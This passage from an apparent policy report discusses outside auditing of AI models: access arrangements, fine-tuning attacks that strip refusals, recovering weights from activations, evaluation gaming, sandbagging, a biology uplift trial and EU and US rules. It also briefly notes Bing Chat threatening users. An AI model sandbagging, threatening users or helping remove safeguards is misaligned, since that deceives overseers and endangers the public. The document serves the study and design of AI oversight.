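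Access to the internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Prompts can turn up examples of flattery, but a failure to find any proves little. If a classifier trained on the model's activations couldn't tell conservative users from liberal ones, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't treat them differently. (A weak classifier might also miss information that the model uses, so this isn't proof.)

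Part of the 2024 paper's argument rested on image-recognition research, which had found that models able to withstand attacks on their activations usually withstood attacks on their inputs too. Che and colleagues later reported evidence that tampering predicts prompt-based failures in language models. This supports the argument, though the gain they measured was modest. The case for fine-tuning depends less on such predictions if someone might steal the weights.

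### Working on the developer's premises

Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors use the weights in a secure room at the company. Auditors could then try every kind of tampering and change their plans as results came in. They could also use the company's fine-tuning code and settings, which may have taken its staff weeks or months to get right. This could save time and improve the results, since a poor fine-tuning run can make a model look safer than it is.

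The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visit nuclear facilities, is a precedent for on-site evaluation. Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site evaluation, but they considered a general system unfeasible in 2025 because AI has no comparable agency and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. This objection is much weaker when the developer has invited a domestic evaluator. In the meantime, Tlaie and Farrell recommend voluntary visits.

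Evaluators who work inside a company don't necessarily have access to its models' weights. A developer could embed evaluators for months and still only let them prompt the model and read internal documents. Any commitment to embed evaluators should therefore state whether they may fine-tune the model, edit its weights and take their results with them. Without such terms, the developer can end a line of inquiry by withdrawing access, because it controls the building and the computers.

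### Tests in a sealed environment

Evaluators can also send their tests to the model. In one design that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to be run on the real model. In principle the tests could include any kind of tampering, although auditors would find it harder to investigate unexpected results than if they worked with the real model directly.

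Keeping the weights on the developer's servers doesn't guarantee that they stay secret. Let *W* be a layer's weight matrix and *x* the activations that enter the layer. If an auditor can see both *x* and the product *Wx* for enough different prompts, the auditor can collect the inputs as the columns of a matrix *X* and the outputs as the columns of *Y*, so that

*Y* = *WX*, and therefore *W* = *YX*⁻¹

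if *X* is square and invertible. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 independent sets of activations would be enough to work out every weight. Casper and colleagues note this danger and add that sharing a small part of the weights could be safer than sharing such products. They recommend a procedure for settling disputes when a developer thinks an auditor's request reveals too much.

Tampering tests are well suited to a sealed environment because the activations never need to leave it. Software in the environment can modify a copy of the model, prompt it, and return only the answers or scores. Evaluators will usually want at least some of the answers, since scores alone may not show whether a tampered model is dangerous or just producing nonsense.

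The technology was still immature in 2025. Tlaie and Farrell thought the most promising option was a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its operator can't look into, but they didn't know whether it could handle models with billions of weights. They considered homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, far from ready for modern language models.

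The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can test | What the developer exposes | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | Whether training removes refusals or uncovers a hidden skill | A copy that outsiders can retrain but not download | The developer sees the data, sets the method and can block the job |
| Version without refusals | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | A model that complies with harmful requests | The developer makes and hosts the version |
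| Work on the premises | Every kind of tampering | Weights, code and staff know-how, to a few vetted people | Evaluators run the tests, but the developer controls the site |
| Sealed environment | In principle, every kind of tampering | Whatever the returned results reveal | Whoever approves the tests and runs the environment |

### Theft, cost and commercial secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and someone then published the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. That leak is a reason not to hand out copies, and none of the four arrangements in the table involves doing so.

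Casper and colleagues believe that technical, physical and legal protections together could make outside audits about as safe as practices that developers already accept. Financial auditors, who also handle valuable secrets, are trained in confidentiality, sign contracts that penalize disclosure, and in the United States must follow common professional standards. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies regularly recruit researchers from competitors, so employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on what they know.

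This is a fair comparison, but it doesn't make the added risk zero. Suppose 500 employees have access to the weights and 5 auditors join them. If each person poses the same small risk, the chance of a leak rises by about 1%. A developer might well accept that increase in exchange for a credible audit. The risk would be higher if auditors connected from poorly protected computers, since a spy agency could then attack the auditors instead of the company.

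On-site work requires travel, secure rooms and computing time, and sealed environments still need research. Neither is likely to be cheap, though tampering can be, as in the GPT-3.5 experiment. Evaluators could therefore begin with a fine-tuning service and a helpful-only version of each model, and reserve deeper access for the most capable models. Tlaie and Farrell similarly suggest requiring outside evaluation first for frontier models and high-stakes uses.

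Companies' appeals to commercial secrecy are harder to separate from self-interest. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. A tampering test also doesn't require most of a company's secrets. An evaluator can fine-tune a model and measure the result without seeing its training data or knowing how the company designed it.

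### RUSI's proposals for secure access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to work out which kinds of access are most dangerous. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff from AI companies. The project, which Google supported, covers only closed models and evaluators outside government.

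They rate each kind of access as a low, medium or high risk for various threats. They consider the ability to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, the most dangerous. They rate it as a high risk for manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, use in real attacks, and access that continues after it should have ended. They rate read-only access to the internals as a high risk for theft and accidental exposure. Prompting also carries some risk, because someone could use a large number of answers to train an imitation of the model.

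These ratings probably overstate the danger of a well-run tampering test. Hurel and colleagues describe manipulation as a lasting change that affects everyone who later uses the model. An evaluator who fine-tunes an isolated copy doesn't affect customers, and the developer can delete the copy afterwards. The main remaining danger is that someone misuses the copy before then. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and include isolated fine-tuning among their recommended controls.

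Their other controls include environments that block exports, logs of each session, security checks on evaluators, passwords that expire automatically, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. They make developers responsible for every technical control, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for most of the others. They also call for common terms, agreed procedures for security incidents, and regular revision of the ratings as evidence accumulates. When they published the report in May 2026, there was no international standard for outside access.

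Shared definitions would help, because "grey-box" access is an ambiguous term. Hurel and colleagues include fine-tuning in grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues list it only under deeper access. A developer could promise grey-box access and meet the second definition without allowing any tampering.

### Protecting the evaluators' tests

Evaluators have secrets too. If a developer sees the test questions, they may end up in the training data of its next model, which could then score well without having the ability in question. Questions about weapons or hacking could also be dangerous if they leaked. Bucknall and colleagues describe the resulting conflict in terms of sets. Let *P*ᴅ be what the developer wants to keep private and *R*ᴇ what the evaluator needs from the developer. Let *P*ᴇ and *R*ᴅ be the same for the other side. Both parties have a problem if

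*P*ᴅ ∩ *R*ᴇ ≠ ∅ and *P*ᴇ ∩ *R*ᴅ ≠ ∅,

which means that each needs something the other wants to hide. In a tampering test, the evaluator may need the weights, and the developer may want to watch the test to make sure that the evaluator keeps to the agreed limits. Watching can reveal the questions and the training examples.

A company that knows a test well can cheat on it, as the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and controlled emissions properly only during the test. Bucknall and colleagues argue that an AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the system throughout.

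Some developers offer not to store customers' prompts, but evaluators can't easily check that they keep this promise. For this reason, the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. Sealed environments don't necessarily solve the problem either, since one proposed design lets the developer read and approve all of the auditor's code. An early demonstration with secure hardware protected both sides better, but it could run only benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

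Keeping an evaluator's methods secret from the developer can also limit what the evaluation finds. After an outside team audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the team find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help without seeing the tests, by giving evaluators more access and information. They also suggest a neutral intermediary that can see both sides' secrets and confirm that each has kept to the agreement. For a tampering test, the intermediary could hold the evaluator's training examples and questions, run the fine-tuning on the developer's hardware, and delete the modified model. Both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control.

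### Independence, funding and the right to publish

Most outside evaluations depend on voluntary agreements, which leaves evaluators in a weak position. Bucknall and colleagues observe that the developer can walk away without penalty if evaluators ask for too much. Evaluators who hope to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism, even if nobody asks them to. A badly designed legal requirement could create the opposite problem by forcing developers to give access to evaluators who can't keep it secure.

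Relying on a developer for income puts similar pressure on an evaluator. Companies generally pay their own financial auditors, so the United States has laws to limit conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues cite the auditor-independence rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and their enforcement by government agencies, as a model for AI. Such rules would let developers pay for evaluations without choosing the conclusions. A public or shared industry fund could go further by making an evaluator's income independent of any single developer, though the evaluator would still need a developer's permission to test its model.

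Access benefits the public much less if evaluators can't report what they find. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the gpt-oss study. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours, and that good-faith researchers have legal protection, but their table of controls doesn't include a right to publish. Tlaie and Farrell write that confidentiality agreements shouldn't weaken protections for whistleblowers.

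A contract could give the developer a fixed period in which to ask for the removal of trade secrets, security details and hazardous information, but no power to change the conclusions. The evaluator could state how many passages it had removed and why. Published results should also state what access the evaluator had, as Casper and colleagues recommend. "We found no dangerous capability" is a much stronger claim if the team fine-tuned the model with the developer's best methods than if it could only send the model prompts.

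## The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

A law could guarantee outside evaluators the access they now have to negotiate, but the best evidence that such a law is needed might come only from the tests it would require. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) therefore argues that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence. People who call for "evidence-based AI policy" generally want strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt costly rules. Both sides value evidence, but they disagree about how much of it a government needs, and for which rules.

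### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these improve understanding and usually cost much less.

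A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can be right. Suppose there is a 5% chance that releasing a certain class of open-weight models would do 100 units of harm. A ban would prevent the harm but cost 10 units in lost research and business. The ban isn't worthwhile, because it would prevent an expected harm of only 5 units. Now suppose that a test costing 1 unit would reveal whether the danger is real. The government could then impose the ban only if it was needed, and the expected gain from requiring the test would be

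0.05 × (100 − 10) − 1 = 3.5 units.

The government should require the test, even though it shouldn't yet impose the ban.

This works only if the test can tell dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose models always fail a tampering test when the danger is real, but also fail it 90% of the time when it isn't. A failure would then raise the probability of danger from 5% to only about 5.5%. The ban still wouldn't be worthwhile, and the government would have paid for a test that didn't affect its decision. This worry is realistic because all 21 models in the TamperBench experiments readily gave harmful answers after tampering. Regulators would learn very little from a rule that only required testing whether tampering removes a model's refusals. They would learn more if evaluators also had to measure what the tampered model can do.

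Casper and colleagues add that existing evidence is biased towards risks that are easy to measure or that companies are willing to discuss. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Past experience can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

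Companies may have a reason not to look for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns staff not to describe product risks in writing, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. A developer that fine-tunes its own model and finds that it can help with weapons has created such a document. If the law required the test, developers could no longer protect themselves by skipping it.

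### Fifteen goals and seven jurisdictions

Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals, all of them rules about process that don't depend on which AI risk turns out to be most serious. The table groups them by what they would provide.

| Purpose | Goals | Use for outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| Public expertise | Government AI institutes | Gives governments evaluators of their own |
| Facts about models | Registration; intended uses and basic information; security measures; computing resources; shutdown procedures | Shows which models exist and how developers protect the weights |
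| Assessment of risk | Internal assessments; independent third-party assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release | Requires outside testing and gives outsiders the developer's own results to check |
| Scrutiny of documents | Access for the public (redacted) and for regulators (in full); comparison of developers' documents in court | Lets others check the findings and rewards careful testing |
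| Signs of trouble | Labels on AI-generated content; whistleblower protection; incident reports | Points evaluators to failures worth investigating |

The goal on third-party assessment is the most relevant to tampering attacks. It would require developers of frontier systems to let an independent organisation assess the risks and report its access, methods and findings. Developers would also have to state whether they have a "safe harbour" policy, which protects researchers who test a system in good faith. None of the 15 goals specifically requires tampering, so a developer could comply by only letting evaluators prompt the model. But readers of the assessment would know that the evaluators had no deeper access.

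Casper and colleagues rated seven jurisdictions against these goals in February 2025. Adding up their ratings gives the following totals.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Only proposed, in full or in part | Absent | Third-party assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Partly met |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | Partly met |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | Partly met |
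| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 | Absent |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | Absent |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | Absent |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | Absent |

No jurisdiction fully met the goal on third-party assessment. The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom each met only one goal, which was having a government AI institute. The totals are a crude measure because they give a labelling rule the same weight as a requirement for independent testing. Some of these jurisdictions have also changed their rules since.

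Casper and colleagues answer the objection that 15 requirements would overburden developers by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. That is a good answer for those three companies, but a weaker one for a university or small company that publishes a large open-weight model. Such a developer would struggle to monitor use after release because it can't see what people do with downloaded copies. Casper and colleagues defend limiting the rules to models above a certain cost or amount of computing, which would exempt most small developers, though they admit that both can be poor measures of risk.

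Another objection is that the documents could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the limits of the comparison

Casper and colleagues also write that in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted biased science and insisted that there wasn't enough evidence to act. To show how familiar the language is, they quote three statements and identify the speakers only in a footnote: a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the physicist Fred Singer arguing against climate action in 1990, and Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill in 2024. They also quote S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco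 who helped run its campaign of denial and later turned against it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

Similar wording proves little by itself, because honest and dishonest sceptics would both call the evidence too weak. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as one group.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies behave differently from tobacco companies. He describes a meeting in December 1953 at which American cigarette executives decided to call for more research instead of directly attacking the findings against smoking. Large AI companies, he says, draw attention to many possible future risks. He thinks they are still protecting themselves, but by a different method from the tobacco companies.

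Casper had conceded part of this a year earlier in *Smokescreen*, an April 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, where he wrote that the analogy has limits because some leading figures in AI do highlight the risks. He remained suspicious of the industry's influence on research, and cited a study which found that 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies. Such ties could bias research, but they don't show that any particular result is biased. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can warn about distant dangers while arguing that the evidence is too weak for a rule that would affect it now.

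A more basic problem is that the warnings turned out to be right in all the precedents. These cases show that waiting can be disastrous, but not how often it is, because nobody has counted the predicted harms that never happened. The ozone layer is probably a closer parallel to AI than tobacco is. As Casper and colleagues note, researchers predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected any, and their prediction led people to check. That is more direct support for a duty to test than for a ban.

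### The case for a higher standard

The opposing position is more moderate than the tobacco comparison suggests. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers called for a high standard of evidence where policy is "highly committal". A requirement to publish test results hardly fits that description. In 2025 the same researchers and three others restated their position and acknowledged that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels had misused calls for evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure from large developers, and protect good-faith researchers from account bans and lawsuits. Researchers need that protection because many companies' terms of service forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

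There is therefore a lot of agreement about process rules. Casper and colleagues mainly objected that the 2024 proposals were too vague. One milestone was a taxonomy of AI risks, for example, although researchers had already published several, and an industry could use such open-ended tasks to delay regulation. They also complained that five of the 17 authors had ties to companies that the article didn't disclose. (The 2025 version lists many such ties.)

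Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, accepts that companies' influence on AI research is a concern, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage it. He wants policy to rest on rigorous evidence and scientific consensus. Rigorous evidence comes from transparent, replicable and sound methods, and scientific consensus is the general agreement that experts reach as such evidence accumulates. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, organise a process like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

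Much tampering research could meet his definition of rigorous evidence, because other teams can download the same models and repeat the attacks. Experts still disagree about whether the results justify restricting a release. The climate panel also takes about five years to produce each main report, which would be far too slow for a decision about a particular AI model.

Some opponents of early regulation demand stronger evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. In *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI is meaningless without past data to calibrate the estimate. They have a point, and the 5% in the calculation above was invented.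 But a regulator who refuses to estimate a probability still has to decide whether to require tests, and deciding to wait also relies on a guess about the danger.

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the bill that Lofgren had opposed. He said that rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and asked a group of researchers for advice. Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) welcomed their draft as a retreat from the "more panicky approaches" of 2023. Yet the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), did not ask lawmakers to wait for observed harm. According to the summary in *California Reframes AI Regulations*, it told them to consider simulations and historical experience as well as technical methods, partly to make it harder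 for interested parties to misrepresent the data, as oil and tobacco interests had done.

### Why the US government chose to monitor open weights

The US government had already considered these questions for open-weight models. On President Biden's orders, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, reviewed whether to restrict such models and collected 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently.

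NTIA wrote that attackers can remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it and then distribute the result. The definition it used, from Biden's order, covered models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous, even if they came with safeguards. NTIA had already accepted that safeguards can be removed, so proof of this would not have changed its conclusion.

NTIA had several reasons for not restricting open weights. Restrictions could slow research on safety and bias, push investment abroad, and achieve little if other countries kept publishing similar models. They could also cut off the supply of evidence, which is the argument Casper and colleagues make about a different kind of rule. For example, Che and colleagues could run tampering attacks on 65 versions of Llama only because Meta had published the weights. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes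 Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) praised the agency for recognising what open models can do for research, competition and public safety.

NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models instead. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs, set thresholds and prepare responses, which could include restricting access to models. They would also track how long open models take to match the abilities of the best closed ones, a delay that NTIA calls the "policymaking runway". NTIA acknowledged that monitoring could burden small companies in particular.

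NTIA admitted that, under this plan, evidence of danger might appear only after a developer has published the weights, when nobody can recall them. It therefore proposed studying the best closed models, because open ones would probably have similar abilities within months or years. It said the government should encourage audits of those models and, where it has the authority, require them.

This gives outside evaluators another reason to tamper with closed models. If a closed model refuses dangerous requests, testing it with prompts alone could badly understate what people will be able to do with an open-weight model of similar ability once someone removes its safeguards. But NTIA wrote that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, so anyone waiting for better evidence in 2024 also had to wait for someone able to collect it.

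### From a tampering result to a rule

A tampering test can support a policy conclusion only as part of a longer argument. The table lists the steps in that argument for a rule meant to prevent misuse of a modified model.

| Step | Evidence needed | What a tampering test provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can remove the safeguards | A successful attack and its cost | Direct evidence |
| 2. The modified model has a dangerous capability | Its results on realistic tasks | Direct evidence, if the tasks are realistic |
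| 3. The capability helps a real person do harm | Trials with people; records of misuse | Very little |
| 4. The help exceeds what was already available | The same measurements for existing models and tools | Part of the comparison, if evaluators tamper with the older models too |
| 5. A given rule would reduce the harm | Likely compliance, alternatives and costs | Whether a safeguard that the rule requires would survive |

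If *p*₁ is the probability that the first step holds, and each later *p* is the probability that a step holds given the ones before it, the whole argument holds with probability

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

Even if a tampering test made the first two steps certain, a probability of 0.5 for each of the other three would leave an overall probability of only 0.125. A government might reasonably act on that probability if the possible harm was large and the rule imposed little burden, but more tests of the same kind wouldn't raise it.

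The evaluation of Kimi K2.5 supports the first step well and gives some support to the second, because the model reportedly stayed capable after fine-tuning. Researchers have to study people to find out whether such a model would help anyone cause harm.

### What 153 beginners managed in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the web, and the other 76 to have the web without AI. Participants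 received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no instruction in the laboratory work.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The result is striking because Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks. They had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without.

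The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose genetic material for one of the tasks, and beginners may not have recognised the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text for teaching manual skills. Benchmarks mostly use questions written by experts in technical language, so they don't measure whether a beginner would know what to ask. OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss didn't measure this either.

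The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages of the procedures that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

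For the core sequence, the estimated success rate with AI was 1.32 times the rate without it, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. At the control group's success rate, about 66 of every 1,000 beginners would succeed without AI and about 87 with it, though anything from 45 to 155 would be compatible with the data. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect, but only weak evidence about whether there was a small one.

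The developers' safety classifiers were off during the trial, but Hong and colleagues didn't report fine-tuning the models for these tasks, as a determined attacker might. They tested models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more, especially when combined with specialised biology tools. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. However, they provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they simplified some of the work.

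*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of beginners who used several AI models over extended periods to work on biology benchmarks. A study like this can show whether beginners can get useful knowledge from a model, but not whether they can apply it in a laboratory. Evaluators could combine this kind of study with model tampering by giving one group a tampered model and another the original, using harmless tasks. The difference between the groups' results would show how much the safeguards had limited what people could do with the model.

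### Added risk and the effect of a rule

Hong and colleagues compared AI with the web, so their trial also gives some evidence about marginal risk. But a government deciding on a new open-weight model needs to know how much risk it adds beyond the models people can already download. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions: it had to be greater with open weights than with closed weights, greater with large AI models than with other technology, and greater with future releases than with already published models alone. A trial could test the last condition by tampering with the new model and an older open-weight model, then giving each to a different group.

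A release can pass a test of marginal risk and still be unwise. NTIA cautioned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't justify distributing another equally unsafe one, and small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

Even proof that a model adds risk doesn't show that a particular rule would reduce that risk. An American ban on publishing dangerous weights wouldn't have stopped Moonshot from releasing the Kimi models in China. Stricter checks by companies that sell biological materials might prevent more harm, since they would also stop attackers who don't use AI. Tampering tests are relevant if a rule requires a safeguard. If a law required developers to make their models resist fine-tuning, for example, the retests of TAR and RepNoise would be strong evidence that developers couldn't yet meaningfully comply.

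The number of steps for which a government needs evidence therefore depends on the rule. It should have reasonable evidence for all five before it forbids a developer from publishing a model's weights. Requiring an independent tampering test before publication takes only evidence for the first step and some reason to suspect the second, because the test is how the government would find out whether the second holds.

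## What laws and codes ask of outside testing

The European Union has come closest to requiring independent tampering tests. Its AI Act lets regulators demand a model's weights, and a voluntary code that accompanies the Act calls for safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks and other pressures. American measures rely more on audits and published documents.

### The European Commission's power to test

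The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and stricter rules for the most capable of these, which it describes as having "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to the stricter group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

Article 92 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its provider is obeying the law, when the provider's documents are not enough to tell. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

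*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access that the European Commission may demand, which can include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. The Commission may ask for at least as much access as the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

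The regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning, but evaluators who have the weights can fine-tune a copy. The Commission can demand only access that suits the aims of the evaluation, so it might have to explain why prompts weren't enough. Che and colleagues' results give it a good reason, since prompts recovered almost none of the knowledge that fine-tuning recovered from the RR model.

A company that refuses access risks a fine, but the consequences of a bad test result are less certain. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if it has initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. A successful tampering attack isn't an offence by the company, so the Commission would have to link the result to a legal duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

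The Commission does not have to evaluate any particular model, and it may not have the staff to evaluate many. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic-risk rules, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 calculations within a few years.

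### What companies promise under the Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and following the code doesn't conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk, so a company that publishes such a model's weights still has these duties.

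The code requires signatories to try to bring out the most a model can do, using methods at the forefront of research, including fine-tuning. Signatories must also guard against sandbagging and match the elicitation skills of the people they expect might misuse the model. A company that left fine-tuning out of its tests of an open-weight model would struggle to show that it met this standard.

However, the code doesn't specify how large a budget to assume for misuse. Each company writes its own scenarios, so one could assume an attacker with a million dollars, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and another could assume a hobbyist. The code is more specific about theft of the weights, for which it describes one kind of attacker in detail, equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

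Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the company plans to release the model, including under pressure such as "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking". How thoroughly a company must test them depends on how much its case for release relies on them. A company that says its model lacks a dangerous capability can therefore test the model's refusals less, but it must still test properly for that capability.

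Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators before release and give them adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes access to activations, gradients and the model version with the fewest safeguards. The code doesn't list the weights, so a company could argue that evaluators don't need to modify the model themselves. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. An evaluation that long would not have fitted between the launch of Kimi K3 and the planned release of its weights.

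A company needs no outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when it searched early and couldn't find a qualified one, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that meets the code's conditions for a safe reference. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, and must not differ in any other way likely to add material risk.

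A company probably can't use the second exception to publish the weights of a model just because the model scores the same as the company's closed one. The code counts the method of release and the ease of removing safeguards as sources of risk, and two models with identical scores can differ greatly in both.

| Question | Evaluation by the Commission | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must test? | Nobody automatically; the AI Office may choose to | The company, before release and after material changes |
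| Who may test from outside? | Independent experts whom the Commission appoints | Qualified evaluators independent of the company |
| What access do they get? | Whatever the Commission's decision specifies, including weights | Adequate access, which may include activations and a version with few safeguards |
| Must anyone test a modified model? | No, but the Commission can | Companies must test safeguards under pressure such as fine-tuning, to a depth that varies |
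| What follows from a bad result? | A fine or an order to keep the model off the market, if the company broke the Act | The company must hold back, restrict, withdraw or improve the model if the risk is unacceptable |

### Audits and promises in the United States

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit may be too slow for models that change every few months, as Moonshot's do. It could also miss a model's vulnerability to tampering if the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own safety plan, because that plan may not include testing the model by fine-tuning it.

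New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. If an incident involves an open-weight model, the report comes too late to affect the model's release.

In 2025, the California bill SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and another bill, AB 1405, proposed a system for enrolling AI auditors. Tlaie and Farrell similarly recommended that national authorities accredit evaluators. Accreditation can keep out unqualified auditors, but even accredited auditors need access to a closed model to tamper with it.

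In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls and an outside auditor. The companies' promises to embed evaluators are also voluntary. A company that denied the auditor access to its model weights might be breaking its commitment, but the accord itself provides no legal penalty.

### When a modifier becomes responsible

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) deal with when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. The test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The Commission assumes that it does if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model:

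*C*(modification) > *C*(original) / 3

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

Modifying Kimi K2.5 reportedly cost less than $500 in computing, which puts it far below that limit. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, $500 buys 250 hours, or 3.6 × 10^20 calculations. The limit, a third of 10^25, is about 9,000 times as many and would cost about $4.6 million at the same price.

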